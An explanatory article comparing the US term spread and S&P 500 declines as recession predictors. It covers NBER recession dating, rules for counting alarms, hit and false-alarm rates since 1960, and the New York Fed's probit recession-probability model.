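# Term spreads and stock-price indices as recession forecasters: how to compare them on hit rates and predicted probabilities

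## The two indicators and the event they are meant to predict

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity. Two financial indicators have long served as early warnings. One is the term spread, the gap between the interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt, which usually narrows or turns negative some time before a recession. The other is the growth of a stock-price index, which often turns negative as investors lower their valuations of companies whose profits they expect to fall. Since the late 1980s, economists have compared the two to find out which predicts recessions better, how early each gives a warning, and how often that warning is false. This comparison requires an agreed list of recessions.

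### Recessions and their dates

In the United States, the list of recessions comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation; the government publishes no list of its own. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A committee of economists weighs depth, spread and duration, and an extreme showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another. The collapse of early 2020 therefore qualified although it lasted only two months. The committee has no fixed formula. It uses monthly figures such as industrial production and consumer spending, and in recent decades has given the most weight to payroll employment and real personal income without government transfers.

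Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives several reasons for not adopting it, including that GDP could fall by trivial amounts for two quarters and that the committee wants to date recessions by month, while GDP is published quarterly. The 2001 recession would not have counted as one under the simpler rule.

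The price of this flexibility is that the event to be forecast is partly a judgement. The committee counted 1980 and 1981–82 as two recessions in part because the economy had bounced back far enough in between; a different view of that rebound would leave one fewer recession on the list. With so few to begin with, that is not a small change. The NBER list has nine since 1960:

| Peak | Trough | Months of recession | Announcement of the peak | Delay in months |
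|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1960 | February 1961 | 10 | none | – |
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 | none | – |
| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 | none | – |
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 | June 1980 | 5 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 | January 1982 | 6 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | April 1991 | 9 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 | December 2008 | 12 |
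| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 | June 2020 | 4 |

The NBER counts a recession from the month after the peak through the trough month, so the recession that followed the July 1990 peak began in August. Estrella and Trubin (2006), in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, use the same convention to turn the dates into a monthly yes-or-no series, though they mention that some researchers also count the peak month.

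The nine recessions took up 95 of the 803 months between January 1960 and November 2026, a base rate of about 12 percent. A forecaster who predicted "no recession" every month would have been right 88 percent of the time, so the share of correct forecasts is a nearly useless measure of skill.

The committee also announces its dates late, because it waits until it is sure. The NBER made no formal announcements before the committee was created in 1978. Since then, the committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough. By the time it announced the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020, both recessions were over. However, it has never changed a date after announcing it. The delay makes the status of the newest months provisional. In November 2026 the most recent recession on record was still that of 2020, but the committee could in principle still announce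 a peak from earlier in 2026.

### Reading the two indicators

The US Treasury borrows by selling securities that it repays after anything from a few weeks to 30 years. Each has a yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it until repayment. The term spread is the 10-year yield minus the 3-month yield. For October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* lists a 10-year yield of 5.07 percent and a 3-month yield of 4.24 percent, a spread of 0.83 percentage points. A negative spread is called an inversion because long-term securities usually yield more than short-term ones.

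These two maturities were chosen because they are far apart. Estrella (2005), in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, a New York Fed Q&A, reports that such spreads forecast the economy best. Ten years is the longest maturity with a long, consistent record. Using the overnight federal funds rate as the short rate would widen the gap in maturity further, but the Federal Reserve controls that rate too directly for it to reveal much about investors' expectations.

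Most term spreads move together, and the choice among them matters mainly when they are near zero. The 10-year minus 2-year spread, which market analysts favour, inverts earlier and more often. The quoting convention can also matter, because dealers quote 3-month bills on a "discount" basis that understates their yield. The conversion formula that Estrella and Trubin use converts a quoted 4 percent to 4.10 percent, and a tenth of a point can decide whether a month counts as an inversion. Haubrich's (2020) survey of the literature, *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, describes 1990 as a near-inversion that becomes an actual one under slightly different conventions.

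Stock-price growth is the percentage change in a share index over a stated period, usually a quarter. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, rose 2.03 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *美股收盘* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers only 30 companies, fell 2.7 percent that quarter. Whether growth is positive or negative can therefore depend on the index, which is a reason to prefer a broad one.

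The term spread and the stock-price index are both available as soon as the market closes, and nobody revises them later, because they come from recorded market prices rather than estimates. Most economic data lack this advantage. Statistical agencies, for example, keep revising GDP long after its first release. Estrella and Mishkin (1996) point out in *The yield curve as a predictor of recessions* that the compilers of the US index of leading economic indicators often revised it after the fact to improve its performance, so its record may overstate how well it predicted recessions at the time.

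### Why the term spread might lead a recession

Start with expected short rates. An investor with money to put away for two years can buy a two-year bond, or buy a one-year bond now and another next year. If the two routes pay about the same, then roughly

two-year rate = (one-year rate now + one-year rate expected next year) / 2

and the spread between the two-year and the one-year rate is half the expected change in the one-year rate. Suppose the one-year rate is 5 percent and investors expect 3 percent next year. The two-year rate is then 4 percent and the spread is minus one point. On this theory an inversion simply means that investors expect short rates to fall. Short rates tend to fall when the central bank cuts them to fight a slump, and *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), an article from the Chicago Fed, makes the link explicit: investors who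 anticipate a recession will probably anticipate rate cuts too, and that pulls down the rates at which they will lend for future periods.

The pure form of the theory has failed repeated statistical tests, as Estrella acknowledges. Long yields also contain a term premium, an extra return (occasionally negative) for tying money up. A modest expected fall in short rates is enough to invert the curve when the premium is small, but not when it is large. Some of the studies that Haubrich surveys find that the premium has some predictive value of its own, while others find that it only adds noise.

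Monetary policy can also link the spread to recessions. When the Federal Reserve wants to bring inflation down, it raises short rates. Long rates rise by less because investors expect the Fed to cut short rates again once inflation subsides. The spread shrinks, and some quarters later more expensive credit slows the economy. The narrower spread need not cause the slowdown, since both follow from the Fed's decision to raise rates. Haubrich works through a small model by Feroli in which the spread predicts output only because the central bank reacts to the economy in a regular way. If the bank changes how it reacts, the relation between the spread and future output also changes.

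Other economists think the spread itself affects the economy. Banks borrow short-term and lend long-term, so a flat curve reduces their margins, and Adrian, Estrella and Shin find evidence that they then lend less. But Haubrich also cites work by Baumeister and Benati on periods when short rates were stuck near zero and central banks bought bonds to push long rates down. That narrowed the spread, and growth rose. So a low spread is not always bad for the economy, and it makes sense to ask what caused a particular low reading.

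The third explanation concerns the demand for bonds. *Forecasts of Economic Growth from the Bond and Stock Markets* (Harvey, 1989) starts from the idea that a dollar is worth more to people in a recession, when they have less to spend, than in a boom. Investors who expect a recession want assets that will pay out during it, so they sell short-term bonds and buy long-term ones. Long-term bond prices rise, which lowers their yields, while short-term bond prices fall, which raises theirs, and the yield curve flattens or inverts.

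This argument fits the indicator only loosely. The theory concerns interest rates after inflation, and bonds whose maturity matches the forecast horizon. Harvey acknowledges in a footnote that the proper comparison is between a bond with five quarters to run and a bond with one, but a longer yield has to be used because the five-quarter yield was not available for the whole period. The theory does not explain why the ordinary 10-year rate, which is not adjusted for inflation, should forecast next year's economy.

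Estrella and Trubin find it reassuring that there are several explanations, because if one channel stops working, another may still operate. That seems fair, but it also makes failures harder to foresee, since the explanations disagree about which low readings are dangerous. None of them identifies zero as the critical value, so the case for using zero rests on its record. Estrella writes that theory connects low spreads with weak growth but establishes no specific connection between inversions and recessions.

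### Why share prices might lead, and why they are noisier

A share entitles its owner to dividends, the payments that a company makes out of its profits. Its price should equal the value today of all the dividends that investors expect:

P = D₁/(1 + k) + D₂/(1 + k)² + D₃/(1 + k)³ + …

P is the current price, D₁ is the dividend investors expect one year from now, D₂ is the dividend they expect in two years, and so on. The discount rate, k, is the yearly return investors require for holding something as risky as this share. Recessions cut profits and dividends, so as soon as investors expect one, they lower their estimates of the next few dividends and the price drops, possibly well before output does.

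Harvey expects trouble because of k. Investors may decide that shares have become riskier, or less risky, without changing their minds about the economy, and the price will still move. In an invented example, a share is expected to pay a dividend of $5 a year forever and the discount rate is 5 percent, so the formula gives a price of $100. If investors come to expect a recession that cuts the dividend by a fifth for two years, followed by a full recovery, the price falls to about $98. If they instead keep their dividend forecasts but raise the return they require from 5 to 6 percent, the price falls to about $83. A recession that did lasting damage to dividends would lower the price much more than this temporary one, but the example shows how changes in k could mask news about the economy.

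Harvey recalls that many forecasters predicted a recession for 1988 based solely on the stock-market crash of October 1987. The economy instead grew strongly that year.

This problem affects government bonds less because investors have little reason to revise their view of whether the Treasury will pay. In the same article, the term spread explains more than 30 percent of the variation in later economic growth and stock returns explain only about 5 percent, a difference Harvey tentatively attributes to this. Shifts in the term premium also disturb the spread, however, and a burst of hedging by large investors can do the same. Harvey also reports that the reward investors demand for bearing risk tends to rise in bad times, so part of a fall in share prices caused by a higher k may still be a sign of a weakening economy.

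### Horizons and tests

A forecast's horizon is the time between the indicator reading and the period being forecast. For the fourth quarter of 1990, the first quarter of that year's recession, Estrella and Mishkin's one-quarter-ahead forecast uses the spread from the third quarter of 1990, and their six-quarter-ahead forecast uses the spread from the second quarter of 1989. An indicator can be good at one horizon and worthless at another, so we can only say which of two indicators is better at a stated horizon.

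Studies also differ in the event they predict. Estrella and Trubin estimate the probability that the economy will be in recession twelve months from now. The Chicago Fed article estimates the probability that an economy now expanding will enter a recession at any time in the next four quarters. The second event has a higher base rate, 15.5 percent in data from 1962 to 2022. A probability of 20 percent therefore means somewhat different things in the two studies.

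Forecasters usually turn readings into probabilities with a probit model, a regression whose results always lie between 0 and 1. They estimate its coefficients from past data and can then test the model in-sample or out-of-sample. In an in-sample test, the researcher fits the model to, say, 1960–1995 and then checks how well it matches the recessions of those same years. Because the model was fitted to those years, it may reflect accidents of the period, so a good match is weak evidence that it will predict the next recession.

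An out-of-sample test checks a model's forecasts against data that were not used to fit it. Estrella and Mishkin fit their model to data from 1959 up to the first quarter of 1970 and use it to forecast the first quarter of 1971. Then they add one quarter of data, refit the model, forecast the second quarter of 1971, and repeat this into the 1990s. Harvey does the same for economic growth, starting in 1976.

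This is a much harder test, though still easier than real forecasting. Estrella and Mishkin say that it mimics what a forecaster could have predicted with the information available at the time, but this is slightly overstated because the NBER announces its recession dates late. Someone fitting the model at the end of 1990 would have needed to know that the economy was then in recession, which the NBER didn't announce until April 1991. Researchers also choose which indicators to test after seeing which ones did well in the past. For such reasons, economists now often call these tests "pseudo-out-of-sample".

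Genuine tests of recession forecasts are rare, because they require waiting for a recession. Haubrich mentions one that happened because academic publishing is slow. Chauvet and Potter had written a paper on forecasting recessions with the yield curve, and the 2001 recession began before the final version appeared. Their models had predicted it, although the more complicated ones gave a less precise signal.

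## Counting hits and false alarms

Two 2006 studies of the 10-year minus 3-month spread used nearly the same data but counted false signals differently. Bamara (2006), in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve in Forecasting U.S. Recessions*, found one false signal in 46 years. Richard Anderson, in the St. Louis Fed (2006) note *Yield Curve Inversions and Cyclical Peaks*, found that inversions predict about twice as many recessions as occur. Anderson counted each unbroken run of months with a negative spread as a separate inversion, which gave 12 inversions for six recessions. Bamara's count works only if all the runs before a recession are treated as one signal.

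### Turning a reading into an alarm

Counting alarms requires a threshold, and for the term spread nearly everyone uses zero. Stock-price growth over a quarter has no customary threshold, so people who count alarms usually look at how far the index has fallen from a high. Investors call a fall of 10 percent a correction and a fall of 20 percent a bear market.

The size of drop that counts as a bear market is only a convention. *BEAR markets have been defined as*, a page from a market-timing newsletter, lists published definitions that range from drops of 9 to 30 percent. In 1998, *Money* magazine counted a 9 percent drop as a bear market if a recession followed it, so a bear market under that definition cannot be a false alarm.

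The number of alarms also depends on which high a fall is measured from. Fidelity's *S&P 500 on pace to confirm bear market* gives a common rule for a bear market, a close more than 20 percent below the record closing high. Yardeni, Abbott and Quintana (2022), in *Stock Market Historical Tables*, measure each fall from the latest high, whether or not it was a record. In March 1978 the S&P 500 was 19.4 percent below its September 1976 high, so they don't list the fall as a bear market, but the index was 28 percent below its January 1973 record. In 2011 it fell 19.4 percent from that spring's high, which left it 30 percent below its 2007 record. The record-high rule counts both falls as alarms, but no recession followed soon after either.

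Counting a 20 percent fall as an alarm gives fewer alarms with closing prices than with intraday prices. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the S&P 500 fell 20.6 percent below its record close during trading on 20 May 2022 but closed 18.7 percent below it. The index also touched or nearly touched the 20 percent threshold during trading in 1998, 2011 and 2018. Schaeffer's Research's *SPX Dip Into Bear Market Could Yield Tailwinds* (2025) describes a similar case in April 2025.

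Some analysts count an alarm only if it lasts for a minimum time, but this rule would not have improved the spread's record. Half the inversions in the St. Louis Fed table lasted three months or less. A three-month minimum would exclude the two short inversions of 1989, which were the spread's only warning of the 1990 recession, but keep the six-month inversion that began in September 1966 and was not followed by a recession. A minimum depth of half a percentage point would exclude the 1966 inversion, when the spread bottomed at −0.49, and keep the 1969 inversion, when it bottomed at −0.51, but nobody would have chosen that threshold without already knowing which inversion preceded a recession.

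Counting false alarms also requires a deadline, because without one any false alarm can be called early. Anderson correctly remarks that a business-cycle peak eventually followed every inversion, but the peak after September 1966 came 39 months later.

Finally, an index can cross a line many times in one decline. In 1962 the S&P 500 closed below the 20 percent line on 28 May and then, according to the investment blog Marotta On Money, dropped through it five more times after the June low. After the crash of October 1987 it did so 13 more times in a year and a half, according to the blog's *Black Monday Bear*, but few people would count those 14 crossings as 14 separate alarms.

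One set of rules can serve both indicators:

- An alarm begins in the first month in which the average spread is below zero, or in which the S&P 500 closes at least 20 percent below its latest high. It needs no minimum duration.
- Further crossings belong to the same alarm if less than a year separates them and no recession has ended in between.
- An alarm is a hit if the NBER peak falls in the same month or in the 18 months after it. After the peak month an alarm is late, since by the NBER's dating the recession has begun.
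- A late alarm does not save its recession from counting as missed. It isn't false either, since there was a recession.

The 18-month deadline favors the spread, whose longest lead was 16 months. With a 12-month deadline, three of its hits (1980, 1990 and 2007) would become false alarms.

### The two-by-two table

Every period falls into one of four categories, depending on whether there was an alarm and whether a recession followed. The St. Louis Fed's list of inversions gives the start and length of each, which is enough to classify every month from 1961 through 2005. The event being forecast is a recession exactly 12 months later, as in Estrella and Trubin's model.

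| | Recession 12 months later | No recession 12 months later | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread below zero | 44 | 34 | 78 |
| Spread zero or higher | 21 | 441 | 462 |
| All months | 65 | 475 | 540 |

The three usual rates come from dividing different boxes by different totals:

hit rate = 44 / 65 = 68 percent

false-alarm ratio = 34 / 78 = 44 percent

false-positive rate = 34 / 475 = 7 percent

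People often confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-positive rate because both start from the same 34 months of false alarms. The false-alarm ratio divides them by all the alarms, which shows how often a signal such as an inverted curve has been wrong. The false-positive rate divides them by all the months that no recession followed, which shows how often a healthy economy sets off the alarm. Some writers add to the confusion by calling the false-positive rate the "false-alarm rate".

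The gap between 44 and 7 percent comes from the rarity of recessions. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate, then

false-alarm ratio = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + hp]

In these 45 years *p* was 12 percent, so there were about seven quiet months for every recession month, and false alarms in even a small share of the quiet months added up to a large number. If recessions had made up half of all months, the same *h* and *f* would have produced a false-alarm ratio of only 10 percent. A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't prove that an alarm is trustworthy, because it doesn't account for how rare recessions are.

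Counting episodes in the same data gives much better scores. Under the rules above, the 78 negative months form seven alarms. Six preceded the six recessions and one, in 1966, was false. The hit rate rises from 68 to 100 percent, and the false-alarm ratio falls from 44 to 14 percent.

Most of the monthly errors were in timing. Only seven of the 34 false months belong to the 1966 alarm. Another 12 come from the inversion that began in November 1978. It lasted 18 months and the recession that followed lasted six, so 12 months of the alarm would have been false even with perfect timing. Long recessions also dominate the monthly count, with half of the 44 correct months pointing to two of them, 1973–75 and 1981–82.

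Counting months suits someone who has to act on the reading every month. Counting episodes seems fairer for judging whether the indicator predicts recessions at all, and it avoids treating 18 consecutive negative months as 18 separate pieces of evidence. But an episode count has no false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of recessions that did not happen, which can't be counted.

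### Both indicators since 1960

Applied to both indicators, the rules give the following record. Leads run from the alarm month to the month of the NBER peak.

| NBER peak | Spread falls below zero | Lead in months | S&P 500 is 20% down | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1960 | no alarm | missed | no alarm (−13.6%) | missed |
| no recession | – | – | May 1962 | false alarm |
| no recession | January 1966 | false alarm | August 1966 | false alarm |
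| December 1969 | December 1968 | 12 | January 1970 | 1 month late |
| November 1973 | June 1973 | 5 | November 1973 | 0 |
| January 1980 | November 1978 | 14 | no alarm (−17.1%) | missed |
| July 1981 | October 1980 | 9 | February 1982 | 7 months late |
| no recession | – | – | October 1987 | false alarm |
| July 1990 | June 1989 | 13 | no alarm (−19.9%) | missed |
| March 2001 | July 2000 | 8 | March 2001 | 0 |
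| December 2007 | August 2006 | 16 | July 2008 | 7 months late |
| February 2020 | May 2019 | 9 | March 2020 | 1 month late |
| no recession | November 2022 | false alarm | June 2022 | false alarm |

The spread gave ten alarms, and eight were hits. Its hit rate is eight out of nine recessions, and its false-alarm ratio is two out of ten alarms. The leads average just under 11 months but range from 5 to 16, so an inversion is a poor guide to the month in which a recession will start.

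A few of the spread's dates are less certain than they look. Econbrowser's *14 Months, 8 Months, 16 Months* (2018) gives the leads before the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007. Its 14-month lead for 1990 is one month longer than the St. Louis Fed's figure, and it also says the spread did not invert before that recession. But the St. Louis Fed's monthly averages put the spread below zero for two months in the summer of 1989 and two more that winter, though never by more than 0.16 points. A stricter reader could exclude the 1990 hit, which would leave seven out of nine.

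The spread dipped below zero again in the second quarter of 2025, when it averaged −0.01 according to FRED's *10-Year Treasury Constant Maturity Minus 3-Month Treasury Constant Maturity (T10Y3M)*, after 0.12 in the first quarter and −0.30 at the end of 2024. Under the one-year rule, this dip belongs to the 2022 alarm. Counting it separately would add an eleventh alarm, based on an average only 0.01 percentage points below zero.

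The share-price column also has ten alarms, but its record is far worse. Four were false, and the dates of the six that went with recessions need to be checked individually.

In late July 1969 the index was 17 percent below its high. It stayed near that level and did not close 20 percent down until the end of January 1970, the first month of the recession. In 1973 the index was down 16 percent in August and 20 percent on 27 November, four days before the recession began in December by the NBER's dating. In 2001 it reached 20 percent below its high in mid-March, a couple of weeks before the first month of that recession.

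In the other recessions, the S&P 500 had not fallen 20 percent until the recession had begun. On 8 September 1981, in the recession's second month, the index was only 16 percent below its high, and its loss did not reach 20 percent until February 1982. In March 2008, three months after the peak, it was down 17 percent, and it reached 20 percent in July. The 2020 fall took just 16 trading sessions, from 19 February to 12 March, and was the fastest on record according to Fortune (2020), but it still reached 20 percent only in March, the recession's first month.

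Four of the six falls passed 20 percent only after the recession had begun, and the other two did so in the peak month, so none gave a full calendar month of warning. The strict hit rate, which excludes late alarms, is two out of nine. If late alarms count as hits, it is six out of nine, still lower than the spread's. The false-alarm ratio is four out of ten, or four out of six if late alarms don't count as forecasts.

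Share prices themselves did turn early. The index reached its high 13 months before the peak of December 1969, 10 months before that of November 1973, 8 months before July 1981 and 12 months before March 2001. The lead was only 2 months before December 2007, and in 2020 the two peaks came in the same month. The 20 percent rule loses all of that lead because it requires a large fall to confirm that a high was the last one, which nobody can know on the day.

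An alarm that comes after a recession has begun can still be informative if it comes before the NBER announces the peak. The index's 20 percent fall in July 2008 came five months before the NBER committee's announcement, and the one in March 2020 came three months before. In 1982 the index did not reach the 20 percent threshold until February, a month after the committee had announced the recession.

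### What an earlier alarm costs

The obvious remedy is to count a fall of 10 percent as an alarm. Yardeni and colleagues list 33 falls of at least 10 percent from the start of 1960, when one was already under way, to October 2022. Two more brought the total to 35 by the spring of 2025. Value the Markets' *A 10% drop for stocks is scary, but isn't that rare* mentions a 10.3 percent drop in 2023, and E*TRADE's *Correction realities* (2025) reports that the early 2025 fall took 16 trading days to pass 10 percent. Each fall counts separately here, because falls of this size run into one another so often that merging them would join alarms years apart.

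The 10 percent rule raises the hit rate to eight of the nine recessions, including 1960, 1980 and 1990, which the 20 percent rule missed. The 1981 recession is doubtful because the index stayed close to the 10 percent threshold for months and clearly crossed it only after the recession had started. For the other eight, the nearest alarm came between 11 months before the peak, in 2001, and the peak month, in 2020.

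The 10 percent threshold produces 20 false alarms instead of four, or roughly one every three years. Another four of the 35 falls reached 10 percent during a recession. The remaining 11 count as hits, but some of them overstate how well the index forecasts. The correction of autumn 1999 counts as a hit for the 2001 recession, although the index reached new records in between, and the sell-off of late 2018 counts as a hit for the 2020 recession, which COVID-19 set off. With a 12-month deadline, the index still signals the same eight recessions, but three of these early hits become false alarms, which raises the total to 23.

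Excluding late alarms, the false-alarm ratio is about two-thirds at both thresholds, with 20 out of 31 at 10 percent and four out of six at 20 percent. The ratios are similar because the stricter threshold produces fewer hits as well as fewer false alarms. But an investor or official who responded to every alarm would have responded needlessly five times as often at the 10 percent threshold.

An intermediate threshold has the same problem. A fall of 16 percent in both the Dow and the S&P 500 is the preferred measure in the newsletter that collected the bear-market definitions. The newsletter's table lists 18 such alarms from 1962 to April 2025, eight of them marked as recession signals. Five of those eight, including the ones in September 1981 and August 1990, are dated after the recession had begun.

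### Nine out of the last five

The best-known verdict on share prices as a forecaster is the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that Wall Street indexes predicted nine of the last five recessions. O'Toole (2017), in *stock market saying*, traces it to page 92 of *Newsweek* for 19 September 1966. In the longer passage in Popik's *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions*, Samuelson was answering commentators who cited studies in which market downturns had predicted four of the last five recessions. He called this an understatement, raised the number to nine, and added that the mistakes "were beauties".

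Within months, people were crediting the line only to "one economist", and the numbers began to change. Newspapers and magazines of the early 1970s said the market had predicted eight of the last three recessions, ten of the last three, or seven of the last two.

Samuelson's claim that stock indexes had predicted nine of the last five recessions implies a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm ratio of four out of nine, if all five recessions are among the nine. He didn't say in the passage how large a fall counted as a prediction, and neither of the usual thresholds, 10 and 20 percent, gives nine. The five recessions went back to 1945, and from then until his column appeared, Yardeni and colleagues list 14 falls of at least 10 percent and five of at least 20 percent. The fifth fall of at least 20 percent was still under way then, less than three weeks before the low of October 1966, and turned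 out to be another false alarm.

Harvey updated Samuelson's joke in 1989 and added a rule, counting each trough in the year-on-year change in the S&P 500 as a recession signal. From 1961 to 1988 there were nine troughs and four recessions, which leaves five false signals. This test is loose because it sets no minimum on how far prices must fall, so a high count is no surprise. Even so, five false signals out of nine is a lower share than the 10 percent rule produced.

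The Investment Company Institute, a trade group for mutual funds, used a different definition. According to ABC News' *Stock Drops Don't Always Accurately Indicate Recession*, it counted declines of at least 20 percent within three or four months, or at least 9 percent over five months or more. It found 14 since 1942, six of them without a recession. That share of false alarms, 43 percent, is lower than for all 10 percent falls, possibly because the second half of the rule includes slow, shallow declines but excludes brief ones of the same size. But a decline only had to be "associated with" a recession to count as a hit, so one that began halfway through a recession would qualify.

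In Brookings' *Stocks and the economy* (2016), George Perry accepts that most declines that frighten investors are false alarms, but argues that big ones are different. Five of the seven bear markets in the previous 50 years came with recessions, the exceptions being those of 1966 and 1987. He also points out that in Samuelson's joke, the market did predict all five recessions that happened.

Perry is right that a 20 percent fall in stock prices has more often than not meant that the economy was in trouble or about to be. But this is weak evidence that such falls forecast recessions. In three of Perry's five successes (1970, 1982 and 2008), prices crossed the 20 percent threshold after the recession had started, and in the other two they crossed it in the month of the business-cycle peak. The 50-year window also makes the record look better, because it opens just after the false alarm of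 1962 and closes before that of 2022. Including both doubles the number of false alarms. Perry also claims that a bear market has accompanied every recession, which is wrong for 1960, 1980 and 1990, though in 1990 the fall was only a tenth of a percentage point short of the threshold.

### Five hard cases

The spread missed only the 1960 recession, and narrowly. Bamara reports that it shrank to 0.09 points before the recession, and Harvey notes that it nearly inverted at the end of 1959. The miss disappears if the one-year rate replaces the three-month rate. A chart from the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics shows the 10-year minus 1-year spread below zero before every recession since 1950. That is a reason to doubt the miss, but choosing a short rate to remove it fits the rule to known results, just as choosing an inversion depth to remove the 1966 false alarm does. The St. Louis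 Fed note suggests instead that the early yields may be unreliable because long-term Treasury bonds were thinly traded in those years, but this would apply equally if the spread had been right.

**1966.** Both indicators gave a false alarm. The spread fell below zero in January and again from September, and the S&P 500 lost 22 percent between February and October. The economy slowed in 1967 without a recession, helped by easier money from the Federal Reserve and spending on the Vietnam War. Tight money narrows the spread and also lowers share prices, so the two alarms were probably not independent. A 20 percent fall in shares came within a few months of each of the spread's two false alarms, in 1966 and 2022, so requiring both indicators to agree would not have eliminated either one.

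On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell more than 20 percent. The spread stayed positive, and the next recession was almost three years off. This is the clearest case in favour of the spread, and it fits Harvey's point about changing views of risk. Whether the index gave a false alarm at all depends on how its growth is measured. It ended 1987 up 2 percent, so anyone who looked only at calendar-year growth would have seen no warning.

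The index fell 19.9 percent between 16 July and 11 October 1990, so a 20 percent rule records no alarm. Lowering the threshold to 19 percent would only change 1990 from "missed" to "late", because the low came in the recession's third month. It would also count the falls that ended in 1978, 1998, 2011 and 2018, none of which was followed by a recession within a year. The one early warning from share prices in 1990 was a 10.2 percent drop in January, six months before the peak, and only the noisy 10 percent rule counts it.

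The spread was negative from May to early October 2019, according to the Boston Fed's *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, and the 2020 recession began nine months after it turned negative, so this counts as a hit under the rules. But bond investors in May 2019 could not have anticipated the virus that caused the recession, so it's hard to give them credit for the forecast.

One way to deny credit for the 2020 recession is to remove it from the list and count the alarm as false, which gives seven hits out of eight and three false alarms out of ten. That seems too harsh, because the pandemic arrived halfway through the 18-month window, and we can't know whether an ordinary recession would have come before the window closed in November 2020. Dropping both the alarm and the recession is fairer, and gives seven hits out of eight and two false alarms out of nine, very close to the original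 figures.

There is also a case for keeping the spread's 2020 hit. The spread had inverted before the oil embargo of October 1973 and before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and hardly anyone excludes those recessions because a shock that investors did not foresee helped cause them. A scorer who considers what investors knew has to do so for every row. Share prices fell in 2020 because of the pandemic itself, so their signal had the right cause, but they crossed the 20 percent line a month too late to count.

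## Turning a reading into a recession probability and scoring it

A fixed alarm level gives the same signal for very different readings. The term spread averaged −0.16 percentage points in June 1989 and fell as low as −3.51 before the 1981–82 recession, but under the zero rule both are just inversions. Alarm levels also make the two indicators hard to compare, because share prices have no standard one. Economists therefore usually convert each reading into a recession probability and score the probabilities against what happened.

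### The probit model

The probit model has the form

P(recession at t + k) = F(a + bx)

Here x is the reading in period t, which can be the term spread or stock-price growth, k is the horizon, and a and b are the coefficients. F is the cumulative normal distribution, so F(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. F(z) is 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.16 at −1 and about 0.02 at −2, and it never reaches 0 or 1.

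Estrella and Mishkin (1998), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, derive the equation from an unobservable quantity, which one might call the weakness of the economy. It equals a + bx + e, where e stands for everything the indicator misses and follows the bell curve. A recession occurs when weakness is above zero, meaning that e is greater than −(a + bx). Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the probability of a recession is F(a + bx). If low readings make a recession more likely, b is negative.

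Economists choose a and b by maximum likelihood. For any pair of values, the model assigns a probability to what happened in each past period: F(a + bx) if there was a recession and 1 − F(a + bx) if there was not. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability of the whole historical record under that pair, and a computer searches for the pair that maximises it. Multiplying treats the periods as independent, but neighbouring months are not, so a and b are less certain than they look.

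A yes-or-no signal can predict recessions better than the full reading. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, took 122 monthly economic series and replaced each value with a 1 if the series was unusually weak and a 0 otherwise. Forecasts from the converted data were more accurate out of sample, especially around the start of recessions. But their models used many indicators, and the detail in each may be mostly noise, so the result doesn't show whether a yes-or-no signal is also better when the term spread is used alone.

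### The New York Fed's equation

The best-known recession probit is the one behind the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026), a chart that the bank updates monthly. Its coefficients are −0.5333 and −0.6330, and its horizon is 12 months. In July 2026 the spread averaged 0.7822 points, so

a + bx = −0.5333 − 0.6330 × 0.7822 = −1.0284

F(−1.0284) = 0.152

The probability of recession in July 2027 is therefore 15.2 percent, slightly above the base rate of 12 percent. Three months earlier the spread was 0.63, and the New York Fed put the probability for April 2027 at 17.6 percent. The Cleveland Fed's spread of 0.83 for October 2026 would give about 14.5 percent for October 2027.

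The probability depends slightly on which 3-month rate is used in the spread. The St. Louis Fed's *10-Year Treasury Constant Maturity Minus 3-Month Treasury Constant Maturity* (2026) lists 0.73 for July, which would raise the probability to 16.0 percent, a difference too small to matter.

The New York Fed fitted its coefficients to data from January 1959 to December 2009, so they don't reflect the 2020 recession or the 2022 inversion. Estrella and Trubin used data only up to 2005 and got coefficients of −0.6045 and −0.7374. The table compares the two versions.

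| Term spread | Probability, 1959–2005 coefficients | Probability, 1959–2009 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| 0.0 | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| −0.5 | 40.7% | 41.4% |
| −1.0 | 55.3% | 54.0% |
| −2.0 | 80.8% | 76.8% |
| −3.0 | 94.6% | 91.4% |

Four more years of data made the recession probability less sensitive to the spread, probably because of the 2007–09 recession. By early 2008 the Federal Reserve had cut short rates and the spread was wide again, but the economy was still in recession a year later. The newer data therefore include recession months that followed wide spreads.

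The table also shows that the effect of a change in the spread depends on the spread's starting level. A fall from 0.5 to zero raises the recession probability by ten percentage points, while a fall from 3.5 to 3.0 raises it by less than half a point. Estrella therefore advises looking at the level of the spread and not at its latest change.

At a spread of exactly zero the probability is about 30 percent. An inversion is therefore not in itself a forecast that recession is more likely than not. To find the spread that matches a given probability, run the equation backwards:

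spread = (F⁻¹(P) + 0.5333) / (−0.6330)

For a probability of 50 percent, F⁻¹ is zero and the spread is −0.84.

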